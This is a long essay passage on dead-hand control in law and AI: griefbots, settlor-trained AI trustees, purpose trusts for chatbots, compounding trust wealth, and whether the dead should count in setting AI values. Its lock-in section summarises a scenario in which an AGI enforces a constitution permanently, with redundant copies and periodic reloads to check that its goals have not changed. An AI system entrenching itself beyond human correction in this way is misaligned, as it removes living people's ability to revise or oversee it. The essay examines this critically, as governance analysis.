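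Hospitals give way to a family's distress even when strangers' lives depend on the organs, but this supports Maria's daughter less than it first seems to. Those families are overriding the dead person's consent, whereas she wants to override a refusal, for a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated. When someone in England has recorded a refusal to donate, the law doesn't allow relatives to consent instead, even if a patient may die without a liver.

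The comparison isn't exact, because a surgeon cuts into the body and a griefbot doesn't. John Harris, who would take Antonio's organs despite his lifelong wish for an intact burial, would presumably think the law gives the dead too much say. Still, treating consent and refusal differently makes sense for griefbots too. Consent allows an imitation without obliging anyone to use it, so Bommer's wife could leave his switched off. A refusal is meant to prevent an imitation, and it would do very little if a relative could cancel it just by wanting one.

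Better evidence could change the answer. Suppose trials showed that griefbots relieved severe prolonged grief in people whom psychotherapy had not helped, and Maria's daughter was one of those people. A therapist might then use a text-only imitation of Maria for a few sessions and delete it afterwards. This would still go against Maria's refusal, but much less than a talking app her daughter could keep for life. Without such evidence, Maria's agent should keep her recordings away from any company that would clone her voice. It can still play the ordinary family recordings for her daughter and help her find a therapist.

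## Should limits be stricter when a machine carries out the instructions?

Maria's agent could go on refusing to release her recordings long after her daughter has died. A cousin with the same job would probably have lost them or handed them over by then. The law on control after death developed when people carried out the instructions, and an agent that never gives in may need stricter limits.

### How instructions wear out

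In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. He wanted the cities to spend two hundred years lending the money to young married craftsmen. Nobody overturned the plan, but it became less and less practical as apprenticeships grew rarer and suitable borrowers became hard to find. Boston's managers put most of the money into ordinary investments.

Many long-lasting instructions are followed less closely over time. Trustees die, and their successors never knew the settlor. The successors use their own judgement where the document is vague, and they strike bargains with beneficiaries who would rather have the money now. Adam Hirsch concludes in a review for Jotwell that charitable foundations eventually preserve their founders' names but not their visions.

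A bank can already serve as trustee for centuries, but banks charge fees, and under the Uniform Trust Code a trustee may close a trust worth less than $50,000 if running it costs too much. An AI trustee might cost almost nothing. People could then leave a few thousand dollars and a set of rules that no bank would bother to enforce, such as who may use the family cottage over the next century.

Founders of family businesses have always been able to leave instructions, but they couldn't take part in decisions after their death. *The Fifth Inheritance*, an FFI Practitioner article for advisers to these businesses, points out that an AI system trained on a founder's letters and speeches might do something close to that.

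### A trustee trained by the settlor

In 2012, estate lawyers writing in Trusts & Estates imagined an immortal copy of the client as the perfect trustee, before the technology to build one existed (*The Virtual Clone Trustee*). According to *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee*, in the same journal, Avi Kestenbaum and his co-authors planned to train the copy with personality tests, including the Rorschach inkblot test, and by observing the client's daily behaviour.

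Language models have made the idea more practical. The trusts lawyer Stephen Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, describes a "settlor-trained AI" trustee that he and his colleague David Hirsch have proposed. It would work roughly like this:

1. While alive, the settlor supplies emails, texts, social media posts and journals, and answers questions about hypothetical situations.
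2. Developers adapt a language model to this material, so that it responds as the settlor would have.
3. The trust document gives the model a role. It might only advise a human trustee, share decisions with human co-trustees, or make most decisions itself with very little supervision.
4. In most US states only people and certain institutions, such as banks, can be trustees. So a limited liability company becomes the trustee, and its operating agreement requires its human manager to follow the model's directions.

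Murphy sees the manager as a safeguard against the model's mistakes, but the manager can stop a bad direction only if the agreement allows the manager to refuse it. Murphy doesn't discuss in the podcast who could dismiss the model. A court can remove a trustee for a serious breach of duty, but here the trustee is the company. If the trust document makes every later trustee obey the same model, replacing the company changes very little. The document would need to name a living person who can switch the model off.

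Taxes may hold the idea back more than any of this. Murphy warns that a settlor who keeps too much control through the model could bring the trust's assets back into the taxable estate. Tax savings made perpetual trusts popular, so many rich clients would then lose interest. McGuireWoods, where Murphy and David Hirsch are partners, quotes their conclusion that a properly structured trust could probably name such a program as a decision-maker, but that the real question may be whether anyone should do so.

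### Asking Beryl Buck

Murphy's best argument is that fixed wording serves settlors badly when circumstances change. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares to help the needy in Marin County, a rich part of California. The gift was worth roughly $10 million when she made it and more than $250 million a few years later. The foundation in charge wanted to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but a court refused in 1986. The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer told his family to keep *The World* going, but the paper began losing money after his death, and in 1931 a court let them sell it. In both cases the judges had to guess what the dead person would have wanted. Murphy suggests they could have consulted a settlor-trained model instead.

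The model's answers would also be guesses, like those of digital twins of living people, and Buck would have written all her letters before the gift grew. Still, a model given thousands of those letters might detect that she cared more about poverty than about the county, which a sentence in a will can't show.

But this flexibility would also make the settlor's control last longer. Courts can release the living from an outdated instruction, but a model that keeps working out what the settlor would want *now* would keep the instructions from becoming outdated. Suppose a man wants to support only descendants who "work hard". A human trustee in 2150 would apply the standards of the time, or stop checking whether they work hard. A model could keep applying the man's own idea of work to his great-great-grandchildren, even in jobs he had never heard of.

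In *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, Catanzaro (2024) warns that AI systems trained on a person's data could give that person control over property and heirs after death that earlier reformers never foresaw. When legislatures weakened the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a gift can remain uncertain, they assumed that nothing like a person's intentions could keep operating after death. Catanzaro predicts extreme concentrations of wealth and land that nobody can sell, and he wants lawmakers to reconsider weakening or abolishing the rule and other restrictions on dead-hand control.

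The prediction about land seems overstated, since an AI trustee could sell land as human trustees do, unless the settlor forbade it. Catanzaro's worry about the heirs' autonomy is more persuasive. A trust can already reward people for marrying or working as the settlor wished, but somebody has to check whether they did. Human trustees usually dislike investigating a beneficiary's private life, but a machine could do it every day.

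### Cheaper trustees and somebody to blame

Human trustees have faults too. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), the landlord of a market refused to renew its lease for a child, so the child's trustee took the lease for himself. The court made him hand over the profits. A model has no bank account and nothing to gain from doing this, but the company that supplies it might be tempted to profit, for example by steering trusts into its own investment funds.

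In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li (2024) argues for using AI in a related role, that of a fiduciary, who has a legal duty to act loyally for another person, as a trustee or company director does. Companies have struggled to find truly independent directors, and Li thinks AI directors could be independent and could reduce the cost of managers acting in their own interests. She borrows Eugene Volokh's remark that society needs compassionate judgement rather than compassionate judges, and argues that an AI should be assessed by whether it achieves what the law requires of a fiduciary. But she concedes that AI lacks social connections, struggles with complex ethical questions and might dominate a board's discussions, so she wants AI and human fiduciaries to work together.

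Lloyd Brown, in *AI and trusteeship* (2025), rejects the idea of AI trustees for English trusts. He reports that Anselmo Reyes thinks AI could be an acceptable trustee, cheaper and more consistent than a person, with human "protectors" to help it. Brown answers that English law lets trustees delegate some tasks, but only to legal persons who can bear responsibility, and software isn't one. It can keep accounts or calculate each beneficiary's share, but it can't exercise a trustee's discretion.

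Brown also thinks that AI isn't *able* to exercise this discretion well. One of his examples is a 1987 case about a company that owned a hotel in Torquay. One beneficiary was entitled to 46/80 of the trust's shares, and five others to the rest. If the trustees had handed over the shares, the first beneficiary would have gained control of the company, making his stake worth more than 46/80 of the total value. The court wanted the shares sold on the open market instead, so that everyone got a fair amount. Brown considers this reasoning beyond current AI, which is hard to believe, because today's language models can easily explain why a controlling stake is worth extra.

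His point about responsibility doesn't depend on how clever the software is. Rhee argues similarly in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that nothing should run a company unless the law can hold it to duties. American investment law is less clear. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* explains that the Uniform Prudent Investor Act lets trustees delegate to an "agent" without defining the word, and requires them to choose and supervise the agent carefully.

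Elsewhere, American trust law has made it easier for nobody to be responsible. Erskine (2026), in *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, describes a trust that he thinks several states already permit:

- A "trust director", who isn't a fiduciary, controls the investments and lets an AI platform move the money without reviewing each decision.
- The trustee isn't liable for following the director's instructions.
- The trust is "silent", so nobody has to tell the beneficiaries that it exists.

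If the software ruins the family business, no one is accountable, and the people whose money was lost don't know they had it. Forty-seven states allow trust directors of some kind. Most of the problem would remain if a careless human picked the investments, which suggests that these states should fix their trust law whatever they decide about AI.

### A trust for a chatbot

A trust can also have no human beneficiary. Suppose a widower has spent ten years talking to an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, and leaves $2 million to keep it running forever. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, thinks American law most likely allows this, as it already allows trusts for pets and frozen bodies.

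Traditionally, a private trust had to have identifiable beneficiaries who could go to court to enforce it. Crawford argues that this rule had a practical purpose, which was to ensure that somebody with a legal claim was watching the trustee. Nobody with such a claim is watching the companion's trustee. If the trustee pays a friend's company ten times the proper price for computing, the companion can't sue. It might generate a complaint if someone asked it about the money, but the company running it could change that answer.

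Trusts for animals have the same weakness in a milder form. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog, Trouble, and in 2008 a judge cut the amount to $2 million. Trouble died two years later, but a chatbot doesn't grow old, and its running costs have no obvious upper limit because there will always be a better model or a faster computer to buy.

Lawyers who set up trusts for people who have had their bodies frozen have to deal with a missing beneficiary. In Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival*, the Florida estate planner Peggy Hoyt says that she often arranges payments to the client's relatives or the freezing company in the meantime. Relatives are reasonably well placed to monitor the trustee because they lose money if the trustee wastes the trust's funds. The company that runs an AI companion would be poorly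 placed to do this because it gains from every payment.

Crawford proposes stricter duties for trustees, more oversight, time limits and a cap on how much money a person can tie up. She would apply these to all trusts for purposes, which seems right, because the problem is that such trusts leave no one to complain. A time limit would matter most for the chatbot, because it was meant mainly for the widower, who is already dead when the trust begins.

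### What $10 million becomes in 200 years

Time limits also matter because money grows. Suppose a settlor puts $10 million in a trust that earns 4 per cent a year after inflation and pays nothing out. After 200 years it holds

$10 million × 1.04²⁰⁰ ≈ $25.5 billion

in today's money. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would be about 52 times larger by then, but the trust would be about 2,550 times larger. Its share of the economy would have risen roughly 49-fold. Taxes, fees and payments to beneficiaries make a large difference:

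| Growth lost each year to tax, fees and payments | Value after 200 years | Share of the economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $25.5 billion | 49 times as large |
| 1 percentage point | $3.7 billion | 7 times as large |
| 2 percentage points | $525 million | Unchanged |

Franklin made a similar calculation for his gifts. He allowed each city to spend most of its fund after a hundred years, and expected the rest to grow to just over £4 million by the end of the second century, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. In 1990 Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million, and inflation had made a dollar worth far less than it was in Franklin's day.

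An AI trustee would push a trust towards the top row of the table, because it would charge little and impatient grandchildren could not wear it down. Lam observes that the founder's wishes govern the returns on a trust's assets as well as the original gift. Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron who died in 1919, made his family wait until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. Twelve descendants shared about $100 million in 2011.

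One trust of $25.5 billion would still be a tiny part of so large an economy. The danger is in having many such trusts, but they couldn't all keep growing like this. Perpetual tax-exempt trusts may already hold about $6 trillion, more than 3 per cent of American household wealth. If that share grew 49-fold, it would exceed 100 per cent. Long before then, returns would fall or voters would change the law.

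### When there is no court above the machine

Voters and courts can change the rules for any private trust, however patient its trustee. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers what might happen if nobody had that power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. The paper calls a feature of society "locked in" once its long-run future has become much less uncertain.

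The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a single dominant government that wants to keep its constitution for ever:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution.
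3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. This would extend Murphy's proposal for Beryl Buck to a whole country, except that Buck's model would still have to obey a judge. MacAskill thinks death has so far made it harder for any set of values to last, because rulers die and can't fully control what their successors believe. Two countries could also use AGI to enforce a treaty on each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a country might irrevocably commit itself to retaliating against an attack, even if retaliating would hurt it too.

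In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier book of MacAskill's, the economist Robin Hanson argues that living for ever doesn't keep values stable. Firms, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and old software stops working properly. He also doubts that one power will take over the world, which permanent lock-in seems to require. He warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in might itself cause it.

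Reloading the original AGI partly answers Hanson's point about values, because a stored copy can't drift. But an old copy would have to judge a world its makers never imagined, and someone would eventually want to replace it with a better system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that this step is hard because a guarantee about an AI system's behaviour lasts only if each system refuses to help build a successor without it. Developers can't yet steer a single system reliably, and steering a long line of them would presumably be harder. A method that worked could preserve malicious principles as easily as good ones.

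Even Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He wrote that before Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had set out their argument in detail. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could fix a society's goals for a billion years, but weaker reasons to doubt that a regime could last two hundred, which is longer than any human life.

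### Expiry, review and amendment

The best reason for stricter limits is that an AI trustee keeps following the instructions of the dead until someone intervenes, whereas under human trustees they gradually weaken on their own. This favours an expiry date, because it works even if no beneficiary notices a problem or can afford a lawyer.

The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and professors, supports limits of this kind for all private trusts. Waggoner (2010), in *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control*, reports that the institute declared the movement towards perpetual trusts "ill advised". The institute's proposal bases the limit on people's lifetimes, and would generally end a trust once the last beneficiary within two generations of the person who set it up has died. That suits a trust for a disabled son better than a fixed limit of twenty years, which might run out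 when he is forty.

*Which the Deader Hand?* objects that the old rule against perpetuities is too crude. An expiry date does end good arrangements along with bad ones, but letting living people renew an arrangement deals with much of this objection. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless somebody reauthorises them, perhaps after twenty years, or after a set amount of computation if AI has made events move much faster. Its example is Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. Knowing the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

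Review by a living person is more precise than an expiry date but easier to reduce to a formality. Erskine points to automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer even when it is wrong, and thinks it gets worse when the reviewer faces no penalty for carelessness. A reviewer who approves four hundred payments in an afternoon can't check each one properly. It would be better to give one person a few important decisions, the power to refuse and some liability for the result.

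A power to amend a trust's terms can be used to update outdated instructions. Horton (2023), in *Trust Alteration in the Twenty-First Century*, expects such powers to become very important as perpetual trusts age, because even a mediocre mind today can judge better than a genius who had to guess decades ago. But a living person must hold the power; if a settlor-trained model held it, the dead would be amending their own instructions.

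These remedies work best together. Maria's chapel payments could run for twenty years and then stop unless someone renewed them. Her heirs would want the money and the chapel would want the payments to continue, so a court or an independent trustee should decide whether to renew them. The rule about the songs shouldn't expire like this, because living people still follow it. Maria's agent could hand the recordings to her community, which would decide who may hear them.

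## Should the dead have a say in the values AI is given?

Maria's instructions concern her own money, letters and voice, and some songs that belong to her community. If a system that everybody uses should act on what people value, the developer choosing its values must decide whether "people" includes Maria, her grandmother and everyone who died before them.

### Box A and box B

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which starts from an ordinary kind of helpfulness. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. If you know it is in box B, handing him box A gives him what he asked for but not what he wants. He suggested that a very powerful AI should help all of humanity in this way, acting where people would agree if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the people they wished to be.

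Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent, so his proposal isn't a majority vote. He also thought that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Nobody can build such a system today, and Arbital's article on the proposal advises against trying it with the first highly advanced AI. But even a company that surveys the public before writing rules for its models has to choose whose views count.

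In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the dead among those whose wishes might or might not count, along with fetuses, future people, animals and digital minds. He considers starting with the adults alive when the AI is created and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to widen the group. He adds that fairly few people are at the edges of this group, so the exact boundary may not matter much. That may be true of fetuses, but the dead far outnumber the living.

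### Why Leo Szilard has no vote

Yudkowsky's answer, in the Arbital article, begins by giving up two easy reasons for leaving the dead out. He can't say that they contributed nothing, because some of them did, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines. Nor can he say that their wishes would be too alien, as he does about the wishes of animals and extraterrestrials. His remaining argument has three parts:

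1. The living are a simple group to agree on. They form what game theorists call a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without bargaining because it stands out. The group includes everyone who takes part in present-day politics and who might otherwise oppose the project.
2. The dead can't object. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, died in 1964 and "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".
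3. The living can include the dead later. If a large majority of living people would decide, on reflection, that it was kind or fair to count Szilard's wishes, the AI could do so.

Yudkowsky similarly says that people who care about animals can protect them by using up part of their own influence, and he thinks it is fair to require this. By the same reasoning, Maria's relatives could use some of their influence to protect her grandmother's rule about the songs, but the wishes of a dead person with no living sympathisers would get no protection.

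Yudkowsky would give a say to young children and to uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, even though they can't object either. He gives four reasons. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems much worse than ignoring powerless people who are dead. The children and the tribes will live in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the AI left them out. Including them also keeps the rule about who counts simple. He would also include people whose bodies have been frozen, if anyone could revive them.

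The point about living in the future is the most convincing, because a child has a stake in that future and Szilard doesn't. The point about relatives applies to the recently dead as well, since Maria's daughter might resent her mother's exclusion. Szilard's inability to object shows only that the developers can leave him out without risk to themselves. Anyone who thinks you owe it to Jones to water his flowers on the desert island already believes that you can still have a duty to someone who can't complain.

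### Five ways to divide the votes

An unsigned comment below the Arbital article disputes the claim that the living are the obvious group. The commenter imagines five people with different proposals. Alice wants equal weight for everyone now alive, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow people's current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for future generations. The commenter doesn't think any of these proposals is so obvious that nobody could argue for another.

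That seems right. "Everyone now alive" is easy to state, but so is "everyone who has ever lived". The rest of the comment is less helpful to Dennis. The commenter argues that if the aim is to keep people cooperating, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Researchers, investors and regulators would then get much more than an equal share. The dead can't break away, so they would get no share. Dennis therefore needs a moral argument, because an argument from bargaining can't support his proposal.

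The third part of Yudkowsky's answer, that the living can include the dead later, runs into a different difficulty. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who designs an AI to follow society's combined values must make three decisions:

- **Standing:** whose values count.
- **Measurement:** how to find out what those values are.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine them.

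Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because its answer will depend on how they set up the process. Baum compares this to voting on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, Yudkowsky would ask the living whether to share their influence with the dead. But the dead can't campaign as women did, so they would have to rely entirely on the generosity of the living, who would lose influence by including them.

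Baum considers standing for children, violent criminals, future generations, animals, ecosystems, extraterrestrials and AI systems, but he never discusses the dead. He warns that an AI that gives standing only to the present generation will probably neglect future people, because most people care less about events that are far away in time. The dead could be neglected for the same reason, but future people have much more at stake, since they will have to live with the pollution and debts they inherit.

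Measuring what the dead wanted is also different from measuring what future people will want. Baum notes that nobody can survey or observe people who don't exist yet, so a living proxy has to speak for them. The dead did have wishes, and some left records of them. But even close relatives are often wrong about what a patient would choose, and a proxy for a medieval farmer would know far less.

### How many votes the dead would have

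By 2022, about 117 billion people had been born, according to PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (PRB is the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation). Births since then bring the total to roughly 117.6 billion. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) put the living population at 8.2 billion in July. If everyone who has ever lived gets equal weight, the dead have

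(117.6 − 8.2) ÷ 117.6 ≈ 93 per cent

of the total.

The number of people ever born is very uncertain. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gets about 93 billion or more than 140 billion from the same older data, depending on the method. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates only 66 billion. It objects that PRB assumed a life expectancy of 10 to 12 years for most of history, which is lower than any documented population has had for long. Even with 66 billion births, the dead would have about 87 per cent of the weight.

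Many of those votes would belong to people who never had a view about anything. Random Lives suggests that before modern times perhaps half of all children died before they were five. If we leave out half of the dead for this reason, the rest would still have about 78 per cent of the votes.

A less extreme rule would let a person's weight fade after death, as Dees thinks the weight of a wish does. Suppose it halves every 25 years, or about once a generation. Maria would start with almost a full vote, and Szilard would now have about 18 per cent of one. To find the total for all the dead, let H be the number of years in which the weight halves, D the number of deaths per year and L the number of living people:

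weight of someone who died t years ago = 2^(−t/H)

total weight of the dead, W = D × H ÷ ln 2 = 60 million × 25 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 2.16 billion

share of the dead = W ÷ (W + L) = 2.16 ÷ (2.16 + 8.2) ≈ 21 per cent

The second line adds up the fading weights of everyone who has ever died, using an assumed 60 million deaths a year. That is about right for recent years but too high for the past. Subtracting population growth from births in PRB's table gives about 59 million deaths a year from 2010 to 2022, but 48 million a year from 1950 to 2000. Using the historical figures lowers the share to 19 per cent. The formula also gives someone who died as a baby the same starting weight as someone who died at ninety.

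The choice of H matters much more than these corrections:

| Weight halves every | Share of the dead, with 60 million deaths every year | Share of the dead, with deaths worked out from PRB's table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 10% | 9% |
| 25 years | 21% | 19% |
| 50 years | 35% | 31% |
| 100 years | 51% | 45% |

The arithmetic gives no reason to choose 25 years over 100, so whoever picks the number decides how much power the dead have. Even 19 per cent could be a lot under Yudkowsky's proposal. If a determined 10 per cent can counter a half-hearted 60 per cent, and blocking a change is easier than making one, the dead could often block changes they were united against.

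### Would they have changed their minds?

Past majorities accepted slavery and laws that put wives under their husbands' control. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" By "the past" he means the AI's programmers, who might preview the results and cancel them out of shock, but the question applies even better to people who died in 1800.

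One reply is that the AI would follow what the dead would have wanted after reflection, which would have corrected such errors. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve is hurting people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing as something Fred wants on reflection. Similarly, a slaveholder who justified slavery with false beliefs about the people he enslaved might have given it up if he had known the truth.

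People who reject this reply for the slaveholder can't easily rely on it for themselves, because some of what we do will presumably appall our descendants. Yudkowsky says that if the ancient Greeks had given an AI their values directly, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. He wants a method of giving AI values that would have worked even for the Greeks.

But some slaveholders defended slavery because it made them rich, and knowing more facts might not have changed their minds. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's values. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children, a view that would end humanity if everyone followed it. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about rules for superintelligent AI, points out that nothing guarantees we would now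 endorse the values that extrapolation produces.

These doubts apply to extrapolating anyone's wishes, but they are more serious for the dead, who can't be asked whether they agree with the result. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and he trusts distant results less, especially as reasons to do something new. According to Random Lives, the median human being was born in about 1121. To find out what she would have thought about AI, the system would have to imagine her learning modern science, hearing nine centuries of argument and giving up much of what she believed. It would have almost no evidence about what she was like to begin with, so its answer would depend more on its theory of reflection than on her.

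Suppose the method worked anyway. If the dead would agree with the living, giving them votes would change very little. If they would still disagree, equal weight would let them outvote the living on every such question. The dead might have valuable arguments, but the living could benefit from those arguments without giving the dead votes, since people who "knew more" would already know what the dead had to say.

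So the case for counting the dead has to rest on their own claims rather than their wisdom. Many people believe that everyone should have a say in decisions that affect them. If later events can harm the dead, as Pitcher argued, some decisions affect them. But this supports giving them a say only in those decisions. The woman born in 1121 may have a claim about what happens to her grave, but it is hard to see what claim she has about whether driverless cars should save time or fuel, a choice Baum discusses.

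Even if the dead are left out, the living also may not rule themselves for long. Everyone alive when the AI starts will eventually die, and if the AI keeps acting on their values, it will produce the lock-in that MacAskill describes. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid this, so he intended his proposal to be temporary and able to rewrite or replace itself. He hoped people would eventually be able to decide by direct vote.

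### Being read is not being counted

Dead people already influence AI because language models learn from text, much of it by authors who have died. This influence doesn't give them a say in the values AI is given. A model can learn German prose from Kafka's diaries even though Kafka asked Brod to burn them. A model can also learn from an 1850 pamphlet how slaveholders defended slavery, without its developers giving slaveholders any say in how the model should treat people.

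Surviving texts can't stand in for the votes of the dead either, because most of the people who have ever lived left no writing. Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever sent it messages. A small group of persistent users soon taught it to repeat obscenities that many other people didn't want to hear. Counting the texts of the dead as votes would similarly give a few people too much influence, and Leo Tolstoy, for example, would have more than all the peasants on his estate.

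### Following the norms of a role

Everything so far assumes that an AI system should act on people's combined preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects that assumption. It argues that people form their preferences from their values, from social norms and from their reasons for acting. Preferences also change over time, and sometimes a person can't rank two options. It concludes that preferences are useful evidence about what matters to people, but that AI systems shouldn't treat satisfying them as the goal.

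Combining the preferences of many people creates further problems. The standard mathematical approach scores every outcome for each person, multiplies each score by that person's weight and adds up the results. This requires a common scale for comparing how much different people care, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that there is one. They also think that calculating the best outcome for all humanity is too hard for any single system, and that no developer able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial. A common scale is even harder to find when some of the people are dead. Nobody can say, for example, how much a farmer in 1121 cared about her prayers compared with how much a commuter in 2026 cares about a shorter journey.

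They propose instead that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people with a stake in it would negotiate. A driverless car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Certain people might have a veto over some kinds of decision. For example, if most users wanted a model that could generate copyrighted stories, the copyright holders might still be able to refuse.

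Under this approach, the dead would have no share of a general vote, but AI systems in particular roles could still protect their wishes. Human executors already have to follow wills, and lawyers have to keep many of their clients' secrets after the clients die. An AI system that did these jobs could follow the same standards. The agent that holds Maria's letters would then give her wishes a great deal of weight, while a program that teaches algebra would give them none. Her refusal of a voice clone could work like the copyright holders' veto. This seems better than giving her a tiny fraction of a vote on everything, because her wishes would count in the few matters that closely concern her.

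Somebody still has to decide who has a stake, which is Baum's question about standing. The dead can't negotiate, but everyone who does will die one day, so they have some reason to want good rules for executors and griefbots. They may also accept Chen's argument that we should treat past people as we hope later people will treat us. But negotiators thinking of their own deaths will mostly protect the kinds of wishes they have themselves. Few will have a rule about ceremonial songs, so Maria's community would need its own representatives.

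The woman born in 1121 has no community that anyone could identify. The most she could get from such negotiations is a general rule that living people adopt for all the dead, such as one against disturbing graves without good reason.
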